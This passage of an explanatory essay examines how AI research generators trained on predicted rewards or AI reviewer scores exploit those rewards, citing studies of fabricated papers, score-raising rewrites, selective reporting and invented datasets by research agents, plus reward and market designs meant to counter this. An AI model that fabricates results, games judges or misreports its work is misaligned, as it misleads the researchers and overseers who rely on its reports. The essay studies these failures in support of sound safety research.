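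Pairwise accuracy is how often the predictor put two proposals for the same situation in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The overestimate is the predicted reward minus the real one. Training makes proposals with an above-average predicted reward more likely, and the third row of the table gives the share of them whose real reward was below average.

| | Fixed records | Refreshed records |
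|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.72 at step 16, 0.37 at step 128 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Overestimate | about 2.0 at step 96 | 0.85 at step 96, 0.17 at step 128 |
| Wrongly encouraged proposals | 18% at step 16, 55% at step 128 | 30% to 36% |

An accuracy of 0.37 means that reversing the predictor's ranking would have worked better than following it. Random noise can only push accuracy toward 0.5. Accuracy can fall below 0.5 if the generator keeps writing a type of proposal that the predictor overestimates, because the predictor then ranks those proposals above better ones.

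The two generators wrote different proposals by the end, so the table alone can't show that the records caused the difference. Lin and colleagues therefore scored LM2LM's proposals twice, once with the original 100 records and once with the updated ones. Accuracy rose from 0.49 with the original records to 0.64 with the updated ones at step 64, and from 0.44 to 0.61 at step 128. Since the proposals were identical, the updated records must account for the improvement.

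The table also suggests how much two runs can differ by chance. At step 16, neither predictor had received new records, yet the share of wrongly encouraged proposals was 18% in one run and at least 30% in the other. The paper's error ranges cover variation between test situations, not between training runs. Still, the later rise from 18% to 55% is about three times as large as the difference between the runs at step 16.

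The paper's appendix gives an example of how the ranking went wrong. One proposal for NanoChat, a family of small language models, was to change how many tokens the optimizer processes before each weight update. None of the 100 initial records covered this change. The predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real reward on the test tasks was about −1.46. At first, about 30% of each generator's NanoChat proposals included the change. When the records stayed fixed, the share rose to 79% by step 64.

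LM2LM made the same mistake at first. But when its first refresh ran seven proposals with this change, five did worse than the reference recipe, and the predictor then cut the reward to −1.66. The share kept rising, to 45% at step 24, and then fell to 8% by step 64. Training had made an overrated type of proposal common, as with the polished claims in the earlier example.

Training can also spread a change that works. The predictor gave high rewards to a different optimizer on two other families, OLMo-3 and Qwen3, and penalized it heavily on NanoChat. The optimizer's share of OLMo-3 proposals rose from 7% to 78%, and its share of NanoChat proposals fell to zero. Both shifts were right. On the test tasks, 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals with this optimizer and all of the Qwen3 ones improved on the reference recipe. In the training logs, the rise on OLMo-3 looks much like the bad change's rise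 from 30% to 79%, and the researchers could tell the two apart only by running the proposals.

### Ranking accuracy and real gains

The test tasks measure error in bits per byte, and gains are given in thousandths of a bit per byte. Before training, the generator's proposals made the models worse on average, with a gain of −7.94. After 96 steps of LM2LM, the average gain was 17.06, a 1.28% reduction in error. Proposals written by GPT-6 Sol without training had an average gain of 6.51. The share of LM2LM's proposals that made a model worse fell from 70% to 39%. In 18 further situations with diffusion models, which fill in text in a different order, that share fell from 60% to 8%.

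The average depends heavily on the Qwen3 family, which supplied 12 of the 60 situations but about four-fifths of the total gain. Without Qwen3, the average is 4.42. Familiarity with Qwen3 doesn't seem to explain its large share, because in a separate run with no Qwen3 tasks or records in training, the generator still averaged 53.72 on that family.

Training on predicted rewards also worked better than imitating the few real successes. The researchers took the proposals that had produced a gain from 300 real runs and fine-tuned the same base model on only those. The fine-tuned model's new proposals averaged −22.95, worse than the untrained model's.

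A predictor's ranking accuracy and the generator's real gains need not move together. LM2LM's average gain was 1.81 at step 16, 10.85 at step 40, 18.01 at step 64, 17.06 at step 96 and 19.40 at step 128, while pairwise accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69 throughout. Accuracy indicates whether the next update is likely to help, but the real gain depends on every update so far, so a generator can keep much of what it learned early on even after the predictor begins to rank its proposals backwards. The drop in accuracy to 0.37 therefore doesn't show how much worse the proposals became.

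The run with 100 fixed records had a lower overall average gain at step 96 than LM2LM's 17.06, but the paper shows its value only in a chart. LM2LM did better in 74% of the situations. The clearest harm was on NanoChat, where the fixed-record generator averaged −10.84 and LM2LM −1.89. The untrained generator had averaged −11.28 there, so 96 steps of training on the fixed predictor barely improved it. The NanoChat family alone lowers the fixed-record generator's overall average by about 2.5 compared with LM2LM's. Even with refreshing, LM2LM's average NanoChat proposal was slightly worse than leaving the recipe alone.

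### Which proposals to test

Lin and colleagues also varied which outcomes the predictor received. Apart from the records, the four versions had the same set-up.

| Records in the predictor's prompt | Real runs | Average gain at step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 initial, then 100 top-rated current proposals (LM2LM) | 200 | 17.06 |
| 100 initial and 100 random ones, fixed from the start | 200 | 14.76 |
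| 100 initial, then 100 random current proposals | 200 | 10.84 |
| 100 initial, fixed | 100 | below 17.06 |

(The 10.84 here has the same digits as the NanoChat result above by coincidence.)

Testing the top-rated proposals is a direct way to find overestimates, because training is about to make those proposals more common. Random tests can miss them. When proposals were tested at random, the first refresh included none with the harmful NanoChat change. The share of NanoChat proposals with that change reached 80% at step 48, when the second refresh had begun to correct the reward but the generator had not yet adjusted. By step 96 the share was below 3%, so random testing mostly delayed the correction.

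A second mistake persisted. In the first random batch, an OLMo-3 proposal replaced part of the model's attention mechanism and reduced the error on its training task by 1.43%. The predictor had given this change a reward of about −0.6, but with the new record in its prompt, it raised the reward to +0.8 and later to +1.2. By step 96, more than half of the generator's OLMo-3 test proposals included the change, and those proposals made the models worse by 16.4 on average. The average for the whole OLMo-3 family fell to −6.37, compared with 7.39 under LM2LM.

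OLMo-3 made up 29 of the 60 test situations, so this drop lowers the overall average by about 6.7, more than the full 6.2 difference between top-rated and random testing. On the other families combined, random testing did slightly better.

A single misleading record may also explain a more surprising result in the table, which the paper doesn't discuss: random tests of current proposals did worse than 100 extra random records that never changed. Another random batch might not have contained such a record. The fixed version also had all 200 records from the first step, while the random-test version didn't reach 200 until after step 64. One result for each version isn't enough to conclude that random tests are generally worse than old data.

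The misleading record probably reflected a real improvement, since 1.43% is more than three times the largest variation between repeated runs on the OLMo-3 test tasks. The change seems to have helped on one task and harmed others, and the predictor generalized too far from the one success. A pricing model could also generalize too far from a claim that correctly resolves as true.

Testing only top-rated proposals also misses good proposals that the predictor underrates, and it gives a biased picture of how the generator's proposals perform on average. Testing randomly chosen proposals avoids both problems. In this experiment, the outcomes of those random tests were only added to the predictor's prompt, not used to correct the rewards themselves.

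### Correcting predictions with a few real runs

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) present WMRL in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. Their agents write programs for machine-learning competitions, and a program's score is the percentage of the real leaderboard it would beat. The predictor, a frozen copy of the agent's base model, reads a program and estimates its score. The table shows results on held-out competitions for agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

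| Source of the reward | Score, 4B agent | Score, 9B agent | GPU-hours, 9B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 | |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions corrected with real runs | 16.4 | 21.6 | 349 |

Training on predictions alone produced about 70% of the improvement that training on real runs did, with less than a third of the computation. On a second benchmark, it produced 70% of the improvement for the smaller agent and 56% for the larger one. Training on a fixed predictor can therefore be worthwhile, though the harm from the predictor's errors depends on their size and on how long training lasts.

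The corrected version runs about 10% of the groups of programs for real. It uses the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and refits the curve as new results arrive. It also gives more weight to updates based on real runs when the predictions are poor. Mixing real and predicted rewards in the same proportions without these steps gave scores of 13.5 and 16.8, both lower than the score from training on real runs only.

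The curve never slopes downward, so it can't rank a program above one with a higher predicted score. It can flatten a range in which higher predictions don't go with better results, so that the agent gains nothing from raising its predicted score within that range. But Yang and colleagues fit one curve to all the results, so their method would probably not have fixed the NanoChat error if LM2LM had used it. The predictor was wrong about one change in one family, while its other high ratings were often right.

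The paper also derives a bound on how far an agent can end up from the best possible score. For training on predictions only, the bound includes a term proportional to the square of the predictor's largest bias, which more training doesn't shrink. With regular real runs and some further assumptions, the term shrinks toward zero. The bound doesn't explain why the corrected version beat training on real runs alone, by 1.2 to 3.1 points across the two agents and two benchmarks.

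### Ideas that other models prefer

In the experiments so far, researchers ran what the generator wrote. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on a judge's preferences and then had other language models evaluate it.

The judge is a language model that Tong and colleagues trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the paper with more citations. The version that served as the reward has 4 billion parameters. Training raised its accuracy from 58% to 77% on test pairs shown in both orders.

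The generator reads a paper's title and abstract and writes eight ideas for follow-up studies, each consisting of a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because each comparison has one winner, the average reward is always 0.5, so a laboratory using this method could not detect growing overestimation by watching the reward.

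After training, a generator with 30 billion parameters produced ideas that beat those of its base model in 81.5% of comparisons. Three other language models picked the winners by majority vote. Like the judge used in training, they predicted which of the two ideas would get more citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

As a control, Tong and colleagues trained another generator with a judge that had not been trained on citations. That generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons, against 50% for an even split, so the untrained judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. Language models may already encode a good deal about what makes a paper influential, or they may all favor certain kinds of abstract, which the generator learned to write. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because language models both rewarded the generator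 and decided the comparisons.

The paper defends its panel of three models by reporting that the panel picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But those papers did not come from a generator trained to win such comparisons, so the panel could be accurate on them and still overrate the generator's ideas. Similarly, the predictor with fixed records ranked proposals well at step 16 but worse than chance at step 128. Citations are also a poor test of truth. An idea's abstract can describe a result that nobody has obtained, and the panel cannot check it.

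In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after this work. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.

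*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. The model's ideas scored higher on effectiveness at first (6.00 against 4.83) and lower at the end (4.13 against 4.78), although the final difference was not statistically significant.

Nobody had trained this language model on reviewers' scores, but the system produced 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and used a language model to rank them. If the ranking model and the human reviewers tended to overrate the same ideas, some of the later fall may be the optimizer's curse. Training a generator on a judge's scores favors ideas the judge overrates even more strongly. An advantage of 1.17 points in expected effectiveness disappeared when people ran the experiments, so the trained generator's win rate of 81.5% before any experiment doesn't show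 whether its ideas work better, equally well or worse.

A small experiment could directly test whether the training produced better ideas or only ideas that models rate more highly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested its predictor on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas. Carrying out a similar number of ideas from both the trained generator and its base model would give a first estimate of how much the training improved actual results.

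## How a claim can earn a high price without being true or worth knowing

A high price can reward a false claim if the pricing model treats a persuasive write-up as evidence. It can also reward a claim that is almost certainly true but of no use to anyone. Better pricing models would lower the price of a persuasive false claim, but they would still give an obviously true claim a price near 1.

The evidence on persuasive write-ups comes from experiments in which AI reviewers scored whole papers. Nobody traded in these experiments, and a review score reflects clarity and importance as well as truth, so it is only a rough substitute for a market price.

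### Papers about experiments that never happened

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept fabricated research. An agent running on GPT-5 received a topic and a general style of manipulation, then made up the results, drew the figures and wrote the paper without running any experiments. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the scores.

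To decide what counted as acceptance, the researchers had the same three models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They set a strict cutoff that matched the conference's 32% acceptance rate, and a looser one above which they estimated that a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

Fabricated papers that exaggerated their gains passed the strict cutoff 67% of the time and the looser one 82%. The least successful style, which relied on favorable comparisons, passed the strict cutoff 32% of the time, about as often as real submissions.

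For 40% of the papers with exaggerated gains, at least one reviewer questioned the paper's integrity. Nearly all of these concerns came from o3, which still gave an accepting score to a third of the papers it had questioned. A reward uses only the score, so a doubt raised in the text of a review has no effect on training unless it lowers the score.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check for fabrication while reviewing 100 papers, half of them real and half fabricated. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the strict cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. These rates combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show how many of the extra accepted papers were fabricated. The check also detected fabrication poorly. With it, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, and the other two models flagged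 none of the fabricated papers.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that the average of independent reviews converges quickly as their number grows, but it converges to the average score that such reviewers give, which may be far too high. A price averaged over pricing models that share a weakness can be too high for the same reason.

The experiment may understate the problem in a training loop, because the paper-writing agent had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, whereas training would reward it for whatever they rated highly. But the reviewers were 2025 models that read each paper once and couldn't run code, so the experiment may also overstate the problem. Nobody appears to have repeated it with newer reviewers that can run code, though several 2026 studies address parts of it.

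### Rewriting a paper until its score rises

One of those studies, *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), added the feedback. An agent revised real papers, and it could change only their framing and explanation, not their data, figures, equations or results. After each round the agent read new reviews and kept the revision only if they had improved. The collection held more than 500 papers, and the reviewers were again models from 2025.

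Within eight rounds, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of the papers gained at least a full point. Feedback greatly increased the gains. On a subset of papers reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4, a single rewrite added 0.33 points, while the full method added 1.53. An agent that revised repeatedly without trying to game the reviewer added 0.90, so ordinary attempts to satisfy a reviewer can produce more than half of the full method's gain.

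Even a single rewrite is a concern because any author can do it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that it needs no hidden instructions and breaks no current conference policy. A survey, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), cites an average gain of 0.45 points from rewriting papers without changing their science.

In the experiment with feedback, earning more praise was easier than removing criticism. Reviewers saw greater strengths after 86% of the rounds, but their criticism became harsher after 32%. Sometimes both happened and the score still rose. One reviewer first objected that a paper used only two datasets. After the text presented the same two as complementary, the reviewer praised them for that, and the score went from 3 to 6.

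Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments mostly stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the reviewers still gave some weight to the evidence. A reviewer may also be right to reward clearer writing, but a price should barely respond to it, because a clearer explanation doesn't make an effect more likely to replicate.

### What happens when the reviewers disagree

A laboratory might hope that different models would catch each other's mistakes. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the same instructions and scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. Their average scores were 2.30, 3.0 and 4.23 respectively. The correlation between two reviewers' scores averaged 0.48, so they agreed only moderately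 about which papers were better.

Human experts scored the 79 papers with the highest average AI scores. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Picking papers by their AI scores probably increased these differences, since the optimizer's curse applies here too, but that doesn't explain why Gemini's was so much larger. Bianchi and colleagues also found flattering reviews, especially from Gemini, including one that called a paper "technically flawless" even though a human reviewer suspected selective reporting.

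A reviewer that overprices every claim by the same amount does little harm in training, because each update compares claims. A reviewer that overprices particular kinds of claims is more dangerous. If a generator gets one of three models to raise its price by 0.30, the average rises by 0.10 even if the other two prices don't change. Using the median would prevent this increase if that model already gave the highest price, but it wouldn't help against a weakness that two or more of the models share.

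### What a write-up can leave out

A paper can mislead without containing a false number. Suppose a generator tries 20 useless changes and tests each at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the write-up reports only that one, a pricing model receives a significant result and no information about the other 19.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such selection in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use a language model to choose which of several experiments to pursue or report. They gave each system five experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test results. A sound method would make the same choice both times, because it would ignore test results, which inflate the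 reported performance when used to choose. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the one with the worst 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less.

The systems also sometimes replaced or cut down the data they were given. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used a smaller or invented dataset. Four of those runs reported accuracy of 97% to 100% on a task where deliberate errors in the labels should have limited it to 70% or 80%. The final papers didn't always mention the change. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering metrics.

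An AI auditor that read only the final papers identified methodological problems with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 74% when it could also read the code and logs. It caught 32% of the cases of selective reporting from the paper alone and 67% with the code and logs, while its false alarms hardly changed. The researchers had inserted some of the problems themselves, so naturally occurring ones may be harder or easier to find.

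Access to the code can also change how generators compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Anthropic's Claude Code an average of 5.45, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025, and OpenAI's Codex 4.93. AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and results gave both agents lower scores, and Claude Code's lead shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. A uniformly harsher reviewer would have left the lead unchanged. The researchers also checked the papers by hand and found that 31% of Claude Code's, 5% of Codex's and 77% of those by the third agent, Kimi Code, contradicted their own code or results.

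A reviewer that has the material may still not use it well. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gave AI agents a manuscript with fabricated data in which every result ended in the same decimal digits. Only one configuration, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, noticed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found more mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to Claude did, and a reviewer that had to retrieve the cited papers found by far the most citation errors. That reviewer had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the other models already knew that literature.

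Outsiders often can't make these checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that of 24 research systems, 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory that trains its own generator can get the code, seeds and logs. It should have separate software record every run, since a generator that wrote its own logs could leave failures out of them too.

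### When the price is right and the reward is still bad

Now suppose the pricing models make no mistakes. They give a price of 0.98 to the claim that a learning rate a thousand times too high makes a language model worse, and 0.30 to the claim that a new schedule halves the compute needed to train models of any size. The second claim would be valuable if true, but a reward equal to the price gives the truism more than three times as much.

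A generator trained on this reward learns to write truisms. As its claims change from conjectures priced at 0.30 to truisms priced at 0.98, the truth rate rises, the overpricing gap stays at zero, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.02. The laboratory's usual measures of the prices would all look good while the research became less useful.

The generator can also earn more by weakening a claim. If one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as likely to be true. "Lowers the error by at least 1%" implies "lowers the error", which implies "affects the error", and correct prices for the three might be 0.30, 0.60 and 0.97. Adding "may" or "in some settings" can also raise a claim's correct price.

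This problem arises when the generator chooses what to claim. It is much smaller if the laboratory sets the question, for example by asking whether each proposed change lowers the error by at least 1%. LM2LM largely avoided it by rewarding the predicted size of an improvement, so a proposal predicted to change nothing earned close to zero.

Training chatbots to be factual has produced a similar effect. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model to make a higher share of its statements true. The share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some of the true statements had little to do with the question. When the researchers also rewarded relevance, the share of true statements still rose by 23.1 points, and the new answers won 54.4% of comparisons.

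A relevance reward has to be large enough to affect what a model writes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward whose relevance term contributed so little that a true statement earned as much whether or not it addressed the question, so a model could collect rewards for filler.

Even a formally proven claim can be trivial. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a system that writes mathematical conjectures and tries to prove them. The share of conjectures it could prove rose sharply during training, mostly because it was writing trivial ones that had unnecessary assumptions and often concluded that 0 = 0.

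AI reviewers may further encourage cautious claims. In the study of 117 papers, Codex rarely misreported its results, but 41% of its papers had too little experimental evidence, and many were presented as pilot or feasibility studies. Zhang and colleagues note that the AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not.

### Paying for importance

There are several ways to change the reward. Suppose new evidence raises the truism's price from 0.98 to 0.99 and the conjecture's from 0.30 to 0.75. Suppose a judge also rates the truism's importance at 0.05 and the conjecture's at 1.

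| Reward | Truism, if true | Conjecture, if true | Conjecture, if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after the evidence | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Importance × price | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rise in price | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Outcome minus initial price | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

All three alternatives favor the conjecture over the truism if both are true. Only the last one depends on whether the conjecture is true.

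Weighting by importance gives the generator a reason to exaggerate. A claim with an importance of 100 and a correct price of 0.01 earns 1.00, more than either claim in the example. The weight also multiplies pricing errors. If the models price that claim at 0.03, its reward triples. A cap on importance limits both effects.

A harder problem is that the market has no way to settle whether a claim is important. An experiment can show that a claim is false, but it rarely shows that the claim is unimportant. The laboratory would need another model to judge importance, perhaps one trained on citations like the judge Tong and colleagues built, and the generator could learn to exploit that model too.

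*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a stricter reward for ordinary questions. It requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary, and it measures necessity with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. This worked better than the other rubric-based methods in the paper's tests. But nobody can write a complete rubric in advance for open-ended research.

### Paying for a change in price

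Another approach is to reward evidence for changing the pricing models' probability estimates. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) does this with a single language model in place of a market. It prompts the model several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, gives it the results of an experiment, and prompts it again. A shift in the model's answers counts as a surprise. The system uses surprises to choose which hypotheses to explore next, but it doesn't train a generator on them.

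For calibrated prices, there is a good reason to reward the size of the change. Let p₀ be the price before an experiment and p₁ the price after it. If both are calibrated and p₁ takes account of everything behind p₀, then p₁ equals p₀ on average, and

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁).

The right-hand side is the expected improvement in the Brier score. An experiment that completely settles whether the claim is true is therefore worth 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the conjecture and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the truism. Because the change is squared, an experiment earns as much for disproving an expected result as for confirming an unexpected one.

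Honest evidence leaves a calibrated price unchanged on average. If the reward is the change in price, a generator can therefore gain steadily only if it has information that the pricing models lack or if it misleads them. It might have made a real discovery, or it might have run 20 tests and reported only one. If the laboratory rewards rises without deducting for falls, a generator whose claim goes from 0.30 to 0.60, back to 0.30 and up to 0.60 earns 0.60, twice the overall change in price.

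A bug in the code can produce a surprising result that moves a price as far as a discovery can, so a reward for surprise favors experiments with striking errors unless somebody checks them. Takagi's "surprising" claim had the same problem, since the only evidence for it was its author's confidence.

Repetition can also earn extra rewards. Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that AutoDiscovery measures each surprise against beliefs that ignore earlier findings, so a second version of the same discovery can look as surprising as the first. Their method updates the beliefs after each result, uses these updates to filter hypotheses, and favors a more diverse set. Across five fields, this increased total surprise, measured against the updated beliefs, by 31% on average.

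### Paying for the outcome minus the initial price

If the laboratory waits until the claim resolves, it can set the reward to the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) minus the initial price, p₀. For a claim whose real chance of being true is q, the average reward is q − p₀. Polishing the first write-up would then lower the generator's average reward, because it raises p₀ without changing q.

If the initial price is correct, the average reward is zero for both the truism and the conjecture. The conjecture has a 30% chance of being true, so its gain of 0.70 when true and its loss of 0.30 when false cancel out. This reward no longer favors truisms, but it doesn't favor important claims either. A research system gains on average only by finding claims that the pricing models underprice.

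The laboratory could remove the penalty and give a reward of 1 − p₀ for a true claim and nothing for a false one. If prices are correct, the average reward is p₀(1 − p₀), which is again 0.21 for the conjecture and 0.02 for the truism. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of this kind for models that set problems for other models. The problem-setter receives one minus the share of attempts that succeed, as long as some succeed and some fail. In research, such a reward would not penalize false claims, so the generator could submit large numbers of guesses.

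With or without the penalty, the generator gains by keeping the initial price low. Suppose it has already run trials that raise the conjecture's real chance of being true from 0.30 to 0.90. If it shows them to the pricing models at once, the initial price is 0.90 and the average reward with the penalty is zero. If it withholds them until the models have set an initial price of 0.30, the average reward is 0.60.

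Rewarding the improvement in the Brier score between the initial and final prices doesn't remove this incentive. Revealing the trials late would earn an average of (0.90 − 0.30)², or 0.36, while revealing them early would earn nothing.

Prediction markets have a related problem, because a trader who trades several times may gain by withholding information or bluffing (*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, 2020). In the standard design, a trader earns the score of the new price minus the score of the price it replaced (*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, 2018). Over a whole market, these payments add up to the final price's score minus the initial price's score (*Informational Substitutes*, 2017). *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) shows that honest trading depends on three restrictive conditions. It also presents markets that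 don't need these conditions, but their operator can lose more.

A laboratory controls the generator's experiments, so unlike a public market, it can set the initial price before the generator runs anything, or give the pricing models an automatic log of every run so far. Either would leave the generator with no results to hide. The generator could still word a claim to sound less plausible than it is, so the laboratory would also need to write the claim in a standard form before asking for the initial price.

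## Whether traders correct a price that is being exploited

So far, the pricing models' mistakes have lasted until the laboratory found them. In a market with real trading, traders also have a reason to look for mistakes, because they can make money by betting against an overpriced claim. In *I will bet on your success on Manifold Markets*, Sempere (2022) offered to bet in any market that people opened on whether their own project would succeed. Sempere expected to bet against most of the projects, since project owners tend to be too optimistic.

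A trader could treat a claim generator the same way. Once it notices that polished reports rarely hold up, it can bet against all of them and use its winnings to move later prices further. A fixed reward model can't adjust like this, so it scores the thousandth polished report as highly as the first.

### How a skeptical trader gains influence

In the earlier example, the polished claims had a price of 0.80 although only 8% of them were true. In a market of ten traders with equal starting capital, suppose nine think each claim has a 0.80 probability of being true, and the tenth has noticed the trick and puts the probability at 0.08. Each trader follows the Kelly betting rule, staking the share of its capital that it estimates will make the capital grow fastest in the long run. The price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by capital. When a claim resolves, each trader's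 capital is multiplied by the ratio of the trader's probability for the actual outcome to the market's probability for that outcome.

| Polished claims resolved as false | Skeptic's share of the capital | Price of the next polished claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.14 |

After two failures, a polished report earns less than the 0.30 earned by a plain report of a weak result in that example, so training starts to favor the plain report. Nobody had to know in advance which trader to trust. But the correction depends partly on luck, because there is an 8% chance that the first claim turns out true, and the skeptic's share then falls from 10% to about 1%.

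A laboratory can also update a single pricing model on new outcomes, as LM2LM did by refreshing its predictor's records. A market has the advantage that traders can profit from finding an error before any outcome reveals it. In the example, the skeptic lowers the price from 0.80 to 0.73 before any claim resolves. No experiment appears to have tested this advantage by letting AI forecasters trade while a generator trained on their price.

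### What the correction needs

The example makes several assumptions that may fail in practice:

- Claims resolve. Without outcomes, the skeptic never collects its winnings, and its share stays at 10%.
- Traders see current claims. A trader that bets on habits learned from last year's claims may not notice a new trick. The training code also has to record the reward after the trading, because a later fall in the price doesn't change a reward that the generator has already received.
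- The traders don't all make the same mistake. If all ten believe 0.80, nobody sells, and moving capital between them changes nothing. Takagi justified simulating a market by pointing to human markets, where participants have different information and different models of the world, but Takagi's five copies of one model lacked that variety.
- The trader who is right has enough capital. With the market maker described earlier (b = 100), lowering a price from 0.65 to 0.45 costs 36.8. A trader with only 10 to spend can lower it to 0.59.
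- Traders learn faster than the generator. Winnings from one trick go to the trader who understood that trick, who may have no insight into the next one. If claims take three months to resolve and training finds a new trick every two weeks, the capital is always in the wrong hands.

Even getting a claim to resolve can take a lot of work. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a platform where language-model agents register claims and challenge one another's, with something of value at stake. One claim predicted that most links between the platform's problem areas would stay attached to a single line of work. It was untestable at first because it didn't define a link or a line of work. Other agents filed three challenges, and the criterion went through four versions in three days. The final version required at least half of the links to support the claim, counted in the first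 snapshot with 20 or more links. Only 9 of 79 did, so the claim's author refuted it and gave up the stake.

This shows that agents can correct a claim when something is at stake, but it is a single case reported by its participants. The challengers improved the criterion and didn't trade on a price. A programming error in the check at first gave 0 of 79, and Lei and Lei caught it only because the rules required the program to reproduce nine known cases before anyone used it.

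### One short sale and the cost of waiting

Suppose the learning-rate claim has a price of 0.65. One trader sees that the plot shows only the luckiest of several runs, and puts the chance that the claim is true at 0.45. It sells the claim short by buying 82 No contracts, each of which pays 1 if the claim is false. The contracts cost 36.8 in total, and the purchase lowers the price to 0.45. The trader gains 45.2 if the claim is false and loses 36.8 if it is true. By its own estimate, it gains 8.3 on average.

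Now suppose the claim takes a year to resolve and the trader could earn 5% elsewhere. It expects a No contract to pay 0.55, which is worth 0.55/1.05, or about 0.52, today. It therefore stops buying No contracts when they cost 0.52, which is when the claim's price has fallen to 0.48, and an error of about 0.03 remains. If the trader had thought the original price was only slightly too high, it wouldn't have bought any. For example, if it had estimated the claim's probability at 0.64, a No contract would have been worth 0.34 today but cost 0.35.

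At an interest rate of 5% a year, therefore, only small errors go uncorrected. Waiting matters much more if the trader can earn more elsewhere. In a market where other claims resolve within weeks, a skilled trader might earn 5% a month, or about 80% a year. A No contract with an expected payout of 0.55 in a year is then worth only 0.31 today, less than the 0.35 it costs. The trader leaves the price at 0.65, even though it believes that is 0.20 too high.

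Skilled traders would then correct the prices of claims that resolve quickly and neglect those that resolve slowly. If the generator can choose what to claim, training on the price would push it toward slow-resolving claims, where exaggeration still raises its reward.

Traders can sometimes profit before the outcome is known. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that shareholders can profit from a company's long-term investment without holding the stock until the investment pays off, because they can sell once the price has risen. Similarly, the first trader can sell its No contracts at a profit next month, but only if other traders have noticed the lucky run by then. The same paper describes how trades unrelated to a company's real value can move its stock price. If such trades push the claim's price up to 0.85 first, the trader holding No contracts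 has a large loss on paper and may run out of capital before the experiment proves it right.

A laboratory that runs its own market can reduce the cost of waiting for slow claims to resolve by paying interest on the money tied up in them or by giving each AI trader a separate budget for them. With separate budgets, however, a trader's winnings on fast claims no longer give it more influence over slow ones.

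### Polish that misleads nobody

Even traders who are never fooled may not stop the generator from polishing its reports. The economist Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed this for company managers who care about their share price. A simplified version fits research claims. Let

signal = quality + polish + noise,

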